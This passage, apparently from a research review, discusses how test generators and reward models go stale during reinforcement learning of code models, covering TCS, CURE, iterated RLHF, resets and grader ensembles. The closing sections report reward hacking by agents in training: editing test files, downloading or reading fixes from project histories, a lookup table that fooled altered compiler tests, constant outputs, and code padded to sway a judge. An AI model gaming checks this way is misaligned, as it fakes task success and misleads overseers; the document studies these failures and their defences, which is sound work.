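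Both models had 7 billion parameters and wrote the tests used to select their answers. The model trained on fixed data averaged 37.40% and TCS averaged 44.57% across TACO and LiveCodeBench, each with and without public tests as a first filter.

Fresh data is only one possible cause of this 7.2-point gap. The fixed-data model was trained by imitation and TCS by reinforcement learning, and the fixed programs came from a different, larger model. Most of the gap also exists before tests are used to select among programs. A single program from the fixed-data model was correct 25.53% of the time, compared with 30.56% for TCS, a difference of 5.0 points. Selection added 11.9 points for the fixed-data model and 14.0 for TCS, so better selection accounts for at most about 2 points of the gap.

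One could isolate the effect of fresh errors by running stage 2 twice with the same rewards, once with the rolling buffer and once with a buffer frozen after the first few steps.

In the same experiments, Xu and colleagues also selected programs with InternLM2-7B-reward, a general reward model whose weights never changed. The table averages the results on TACO and LiveCodeBench without public tests, with gains in percentage points.

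| Coder (7 billion parameters) | Accuracy of one program | Gain from the frozen reward model | Gain from the coder's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.5% | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| Trained on fixed data | 25.5% | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Trained with TCS | 30.6% | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The frozen reward model helped the TCS coder only about half as much as it helped the untrained coder. This does not seem to be due to a shortage of correct programs to select. With public tests added, the best selection method improved the untrained coder's results by 15.2 points and the TCS coder's by 16.5, so selection could improve each by at least that much.

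None of these coders trained on the reward model's scores, so training had not pushed them toward solutions it misjudges. The smaller gain looks like a frozen grader getting worse at telling good solutions from bad ones simply because the coder changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, had already reported a similar result in mathematics. An outside reward model added only marginal gains for a model that had trained on specific reasoning tasks. They attribute this to a mismatch between the trained model's answers and the general reward model.

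### Training only one of the two skills

Xu and colleagues also trained two separate versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one only as a coder and the other only as a tester. In the table, "selected" means the model's own tests, without public tests, were used to choose among 16 programs on TACO or 32 on LiveCodeBench.

| Training | TACO, one program | TACO, selected | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, selected |
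|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63% | 5.78% | 14.38% | 22.00% |
| Coder only | 11.16% | 11.92% | 18.53% | 21.05% |
| Tester only | 7.85% | 15.35% | 15.95% | 23.26% |
| Both (TCS) | 12.31% | 20.52% | 20.63% | 27.47% |

Training the model only to write code doubled its accuracy on TACO, but using its own tests to select among its solutions then added only 0.76 points. On LiveCodeBench, the gain from selection fell from 7.62 points before training to 2.52 afterwards. With selection, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. These results are direct evidence that coding skill can improve faster than testing skill, even when the same model does both.

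Selection could also help less because a trained coder's attempts tend to resemble one another, but on LiveCodeBench the coder-only model's own tests often failed to pick out a correct program when there was one. When Xu and colleagues first filtered the programs with public tests, accuracy reached 33.90%, so at least one of the 32 programs was correct for at least a third of the problems.

The result could mean that training as a coder made the model worse at writing tests, or that its tests stayed the same while its errors became harder to catch. Only the second is staleness. Running each model's tests on the other's programs would show how much each effect contributes.

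The CURE paper reports a similar result for a 14-billion-parameter model. After 100 steps of training only as a coder, the model was no better at writing accurate tests, and it gained less from selection than a model trained in both roles did.

Other kinds of checking do not all follow this pattern. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) studied models that judge answers instead of writing tests. Their skill at judging final answers improved along with their skill at producing answers, but their skill at judging the full written reasoning was negatively correlated with their skill at producing answers (r = −0.53). Writing a good test is probably more like judging the reasoning, since both require working through the details, but the study did not examine test writing.

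The model trained in both roles also scored higher as a coder than the one trained only to code, by 1.2 points on TACO and 2.1 on LiveCodeBench. Both runs had 450 steps, and TCS spent part of each batch on writing tests. Looking for faults in code may therefore teach a model something about writing code. However, Xu and colleagues report no repeated training runs to show how much these differences vary by chance.

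### Testers from outside

CodeRM-8B, the frozen tester that improved all four coders on HumanEval+, did poorly with the 7-billion-parameter TCS coder. On TACO, using CodeRM-8B's tests to choose among 16 programs gave 23.67% accuracy, slightly below the 24.09% for a single program. Using the coder's own tests gave 35.35%. On LiveCodeBench, CodeRM-8B's tests raised accuracy from 37.03% to 41.70%, while the coder's own tests raised it to 48.79%.

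Xu and colleagues suggest three reasons. CodeRM-8B starts from a less capable model, learned only by imitation, and never trained on this coder's errors. Only the third reason concerns staleness. They did not run CodeRM-8B on programs from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, so it may have been just as weak on those.

The tester-only model is a fairer comparison because it began as the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and also learned to write tests by reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, its tests raised the TCS coder's accuracy to 25.94%, which is nearly four fifths of the gain from the coder's own tests. The proportion on TACO is about the same. Most of what the tester had learned therefore worked on a coder it had not trained with. Training alongside the coder can explain at most the rest of the gain here, and some of that may come from the TCS model being a better programmer.

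Selection also helped on difficult problems. On the second-hardest of TACO's five levels, selecting solutions with its own tests raised the 7-billion-parameter TCS model's accuracy from 10.56% to 25.31%. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 2.75% to 4.00%.

### A coder that never trains on the tests

In TCS, the coder's reward comes only from the dataset's tests. The generated tests are used to train the tester and to help select programs afterwards. The coder's errors therefore change for reasons other than learning to exploit the tester, and Xu and colleagues show the tester following those changes. Rewarding the coder only on the dataset's tests also removes the danger of collusion that Wang and colleagues describe in the Code-A1 paper, because the model's programs earn no extra reward when its tests are easy.

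If the generated tests were used to reward the coder, the buffer would help the tester learn to catch errors those tests missed only if a trusted grader labelled the programs as wrong. In TCS, a wrong program that passes all of the dataset's tests never enters the stage 2 buffer, so the tester gets no practice at exposing it. Such programs may be uncommon, since each problem has at least 50 tests, but a trainer would most want an additional tester to catch them.

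Like Code-A1's Mistake Book, a rolling buffer also has the weakness that a bug may return after it has dropped out of the store. This does little harm while the dataset's tests keep the bug out of the coder's programs, but it would matter more if generated tests supplied the reward.

### How CURE scores a test

CURE also trains one model as both coder and tester, but it needs no reference solution. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the trainer runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on the dataset's own tests, called ground-truth tests, and counts a program as correct if it passes all of them. The coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests that its program passes.

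A generated test earns its reward from the programs:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

The reward estimates μ, the margin by which correct programs outscore wrong ones on generated tests. For example, of the four programs from the list-packing task, A is correct, B crashes on an empty list, C groups equal elements that are not adjacent, and D returns the wrong shape.

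| Test | Correct program A | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list, correct output | passes | C | +2 |
| One-element list, correct output | passes | B, C | +1 |
| a, b, a with C's wrong output | fails | C | −1 |
| a, b, a with an output that no program returns | fails | none | 0 |

A wrong test gets a penalty only if a wrong program agrees with it. This makes sense for choosing among programs, because a test that every program fails doesn't change their ranking.

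CURE needs no buffer because it scores each test on programs from the same training step. But as in UTRL, the tester learns nothing from a task if every program is correct. The description also leaves unclear what reward a test should get when no program is correct, since every test then automatically meets the first condition.

The larger weakness is the reliance on ground-truth tests. If they never include an empty list, program B counts as correct, and the first test in the table, which B fails, earns −1 instead of +2. The tester is then penalized for testing a case that the dataset misses. TCS avoids this problem because it checks each test against a reference solution.

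Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct this way for 350 steps on 4,500 problems from CodeContests. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points, the accuracy of a single program by 5.3 and the accuracy after selection by 9.0. On a sample of Codeforces problems, the larger model's share of correct tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, and its accuracy after selection rose from 12.5% to 25.9%.

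Much of this improvement came from predicting outputs correctly, as in ATGen, but the reward also made the tests harder to pass. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler reward that gave 1 to any test that all correct programs passed. After 100 steps, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests under the simpler reward and 36.5% under CURE's. For incorrect tests, the rates were 14.7% and 9.1%, respectively.

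The finished 4-billion-parameter tester helped coders it had never trained with. Selecting GPT-4o-mini's programs with the tester's tests scored an average of 5.5 points higher over the five benchmarks than selecting them with GPT-4o-mini's own tests. With GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger coder that also writes better tests, the advantage shrank to 1.8 points.

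## Retraining reward models, resetting the policy and combining graders

To keep a grader useful, researchers have retrained it on the policy's latest answers, reset the policy to an earlier checkpoint, and scored each answer with several graders at once. They have tested these methods mainly on learned reward models. Each applies only partly to test generators, because a test runs the program instead of estimating its quality.

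### Four rounds of retraining

In iterated training, developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers, then train the policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how best to do this. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model, theirs with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

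Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

1. The current policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair.
2. A new proxy reward model trains on these comparisons, always from the same initial weights.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO.

Wolf and colleagues varied which comparisons the proxy learned from, how they combined proxies from different rounds, and where the policy started each round. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

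### Old and new comparisons

The proxy can learn from only the latest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a constant-size sample drawn equally from every round. To compare these options, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from its original checkpoint each round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values beyond a KL distance of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high distances with all three options. Learning from all comparisons so far gave the highest gold reward, especially at distances between 50 and 200.

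A proxy trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data than the first round's proxy, so the amount of data can't explain why the collapse disappeared. The newer comparisons probably helped because they covered the kinds of answers the policy had learned to write.

The additional benefit of pooling may come from the larger number of comparisons, since the last proxy learned from 4,000 instead of 1,000. Aouad and colleagues' proposed law predicts that four times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 10%. But they assume that nobody uses information about quality to choose the answers for comparison, whereas in iterated training the policy has already learned to favour answers with high proxy scores.

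Pooling makes each round take more compute than the last. If training on one round's comparisons takes one unit of compute, four rounds take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units with pooling and 4 without. Improvements tapered off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

Pooling is simpler for a stored test suite because adding a test doesn't change the old ones, though running them all takes time. A retrained tester needs both old and recent wrong programs in its training data.

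### Restarting the policy

Continuing from the last checkpoint worked much worse than restarting. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that restarted each round kept improving, even though its comparisons were sampled the same way. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference partly to long training making the continued policy's answers too uniform.

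They also tried a compromise that averages weights:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous end

Setting η to 1 continues from the last checkpoint, and a smaller value moves the policy part of the way back. This partial reset improved steadily on average but couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most. It worked better with larger proxies of 160 million parameters.

Every round took 6,000 steps wherever the policy started, so restarting did not use more computation in this experiment. But only the last 6,000 of the 24,000 steps trained the final policy directly, while the earlier steps affected it only through the comparisons they produced.

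Restarting a coder discards useful skill. In UTRL, 330 steps of training roughly doubled the coder's accuracy even though its tester's catch rate fell, so a restart would have thrown away that improvement to fix a problem that had not yet done much damage. A restart makes more sense when programs that exploit a blind spot have taken over and few groups still contain a correct program to learn from. At an earlier checkpoint where 40% of programs were correct, 98% of groups of eight would contain at least one correct program. Returning to the last checkpoint with good held-out accuracy would keep more of the skill than returning to the beginning.

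*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines a milder reset that leaves the policy where it is. It replaces only the reference copy that the KL penalty pulls the policy towards. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy weights each answer y by its reward:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Moving the reference copy to the latest policy in each of k stages multiplies these weights together and gives exp(k·R(y)/β), the same result as a single stage with the weaker penalty β/k. In the experiments, however, the resets led to a significantly higher true reward than a single stage at roughly similar proxy rewards. The paper attributes this to the path training takes, which the formula does not include. When tests supply the reward, a correct program and a program in the blind spot have the same R, so under the formula the ideal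 policy keeps their original ratio however often the reference moves.

A restart can also show whether a repaired grader works for more than one policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies from scratch on repaired reward functions. The repairs generally held up, but in a glucose-monitoring task the new policy deteriorated when it trained for many more steps than the repair had used. A refreshed tester could similarly become less useful in a run much longer than the one that produced its training data.

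### When recent programs teach too little

Retraining may fail if the policy no longer produces enough contrast. Suppose a reward model learns from pairs of answers, and a share p of the answers is correct. A random pair contains one correct and one wrong answer with probability

2p(1 − p)

When half of the answers are correct, about 500 of 1,000 pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer. When 1% are correct, only about 20 do, and most of the rest compare two wrong answers.

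A tester with a reference solution can compare any wrong program with the reference, so it doesn't need a correct program from the policy. But the wrong programs still need to vary. If 95% of them share one bug, the tester gets little practice at finding others. Adding programs from earlier checkpoints or other models would help.

Training on old programs also protects against forgetting. A tester trained only on recent errors may get worse at catching those the coder has stopped making, and the coder could then make them again. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model, the Hacker, to exploit a reward and another, the Auditor, to detect the exploits. Part of the training data comes from a store of the Hacker's old outputs. When the store is full, the trainer removes outputs that the Auditor now recognises easily. As with Code-A1's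 Mistake Book, an old error could return after its examples have been removed.

The Hacker trains against a slow-moving average of the Auditor, weighted 99.5% toward its previous value at each update. A change in the Auditor therefore takes about 138 updates to have half its effect. This deliberately keeps the grader somewhat stale because, according to the paper, an Auditor that improves too fast gives the Hacker no useful feedback, while one that improves too slowly misses new exploits.

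### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble of graders can help if its members make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways:

- Mean scoring takes the average.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score.
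- Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

For example, suppose three graders give one program scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and all give another program 0.7. Both programs average 0.7. Worst-case scoring gives the first program 0.1 and the second 0.7. With λ = 0.5, uncertainty weighting gives them 0.61 and 0.7.

Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement between people. With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-N selection, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Mean scoring led to overoptimization with noisy labels, because one inflated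 score can raise the average.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, and performance fell considerably.

Wolf and colleagues also built ensembles from the proxies of successive rounds. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores did not clearly improve on using only the latest proxy. With the larger proxies, both mean and worst-case scoring did nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons.

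Disagreement between graders means something different when the graders are tests. If every test is sound, a single failure proves the code is wrong, so worst-case scoring is right and averaging hides the failure. But if some tests are unsound, worst-case scoring lets the most mistaken tester reject correct code.

### Graders that share mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion than Coste and colleagues. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, so they could compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

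Reward models varied more when they came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared one. On a summarization task, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Summaries selected by the largest reward models beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs.

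The ensembles still rewarded some of the same flaws. Under a reward for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost specific details such as numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy has moved far from their training data.

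Testers can share mistakes in the same way. Suppose three testers each accept 30% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones. The table shows the results under different rules for combining their verdicts. J is again the pass rate of correct programs minus that of wrong ones.

| Rule for passing | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |
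| Two of three, independent errors | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0.76 |
| All three, independent errors | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.70 |
| All three, identical errors | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |

If the testers' errors are independent, requiring all three to pass a program cuts the share of wrong programs accepted from 30% to 2.7% (0.3³). But it also rejects 27.1% of correct programs (1 − 0.9³), and a majority vote scores slightly better on J. With a reference solution, correct programs always pass, so requiring all three scores better, with a J of 0.97 against 0.78 for a majority. If the errors coincide completely, three testers do no better than one.

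Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose 20% of wrong programs fall in a blind spot common to all three testers, and each tester independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30%, but together they miss 20.2%. The second tester misses 71% of the wrong programs that the first missed, and the third misses 95% of those that got past both, because the shared blind spot accounts for more of what remains. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this survivorship effect for checks applied in sequence. It also cites Tsui's study of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when they came from outside.

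Results for code suggest that testers often miss the same faults. In TestSuiteBench, the combined suites of three testers caught only 59% of the mutants. If their misses had been independent, just two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, would together have caught about 71%. Some faults are harder for every tester, which is enough to make their misses overlap.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that language models' coding errors cluster, while human errors are more varied. In CodeForce-CoTs, a collection of programming problems, the tests for half the problems missed known errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) hypothesizes that a coder and a reviewer from the same model family are especially likely to miss the same errors.

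An ensemble of frozen testers also goes stale. In the earlier reweighting example, a single tester's average catch rate falls from 67% to 19% after one round. Three independent testers like it would start at 76% and fall to 27%. The coder would learn to avoid bug B sooner, but a bug that none of the testers can catch would still remain.

### Building variety into the tests

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, including a shared model with several scoring heads, small add-ons to a shared model, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several. These designs may lose some of the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found in separately pretrained models.

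Measurements of several test generators used together as a training reward for code are hard to find. Some recent work instead trains one tester to write tests that differ from one another. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the assertions (individual checks in a test) that catch each faulty program split one unit of credit equally. Three assertions that catch the same fault get a third of a unit each, while an assertion that is the only one to catch a fault gets the whole unit. After training, the median test had 11 assertions instead of none and covered three of five classes of fault. The faults came from both mechanical edits and a language model, so the tester couldn't specialize in one kind.

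*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) selects a varied subset of a model's generated tests and rewards the model based on the pattern of passes and failures each test produces. The coder's correctness scores come from trusted tests, so the reward does not depend entirely on the model's own interpretation of the task.

### A second grader for programs that pass

Another kind of ensemble combines tests with a grader that reads the code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes two such methods. On tasks with high pass rates, the test result is multiplied by scores for the quality of the solution and for how the model worked:

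reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

A program that fails the tests still gets zero. But when every program passes, differences in the other scores can provide a learning signal that the saturated tests no longer give.

On most other coding tasks, a grader compares all the programs in a group and moves some of the positive advantage from worse passing programs to better ones. Suppose programs A and B from the list-packing task pass, and C and D fail. If each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, A and B both receive +0.5. If the grader then gives A a quality factor of 1 and B a factor of 0.5, A's advantage becomes +0.67 and B's becomes +0.33. Training still reinforces B, which crashes on an empty list, but less than it reinforces A, which is correct.

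The Xiaomi team compared runs of its smaller model with and without this grader. Without it, answers rapidly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit. Separate audits found that policies trained without it increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed input checks and added speculative code that might help to pass a test. With the grader, patches were smaller and easier to maintain. This drift towards code that suits the tests is close to staleness, but the audits don't measure whether the tests caught a smaller share of wrong programs.

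The second grader can also have weaknesses. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code that caused a language-model judge to accept wrong results. Adding a style check prevented this in follow-up experiments.

### Repairs during training runs

Several 2026 reports describe developers repairing graders or training environments as models exploited them. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed. It describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. The team ran audits every one to three days to look for suspicious scores, leaked answers and attempts to read the grader's files. They merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments during training.

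One repair often led to another exploit. Agents had been finding the correct fix in the history of some programming projects, so Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the code from that history. A later audit of one environment found that in 24 of 66 sessions, agents had instead downloaded the fix or the project from the internet. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team then restricted which sites and files each environment could reach.

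The closest case to a stale test suite involved building a C compiler. The grader ran altered copies of known test programs to catch stored answers, but the copies differed from the originals only in names and spacing. One agent stored the expected outputs in a table that ignored such changes. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When Zarov and colleagues rewrote the programs more deeply, the table missed 98.6% of them. They conclude that only programs generated fresh for each build would fully solve the problem.

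Some environments gave too high a score for a constant answer. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. Most of the fixes removed the credit for guessing. One used Youden's J, the share of valid cases a program accepts minus the share of invalid cases it accepts, which is zero for any constant answer.

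The Xiaomi team also searched for weaknesses before training. An agent tried to cheat in each environment, the developers closed the routes it found, and the agent tried again until it could find no more. Audits continued during training because the policy might discover other routes. The grader also gave confirmed cheating a reward of zero, and the share of such attempts stayed below 2% throughout. That figure excludes any cheating the grader missed.

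Other reports describe similar defences:

- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second judge that inspected programs after they passed the tests and gave zero reward to successful hacks. Other judges looked for gaps in the tests and for hidden tests with unsupported requirements.
- *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents looked up the correct code in project histories or downloaded it during training. The developers hid the histories and blocked general internet access.
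- *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists how often such failures occurred before the defences were in place. Agents read the project history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%.

Most of these flaws were present before training began, and many let a model obtain the answer without solving the task.
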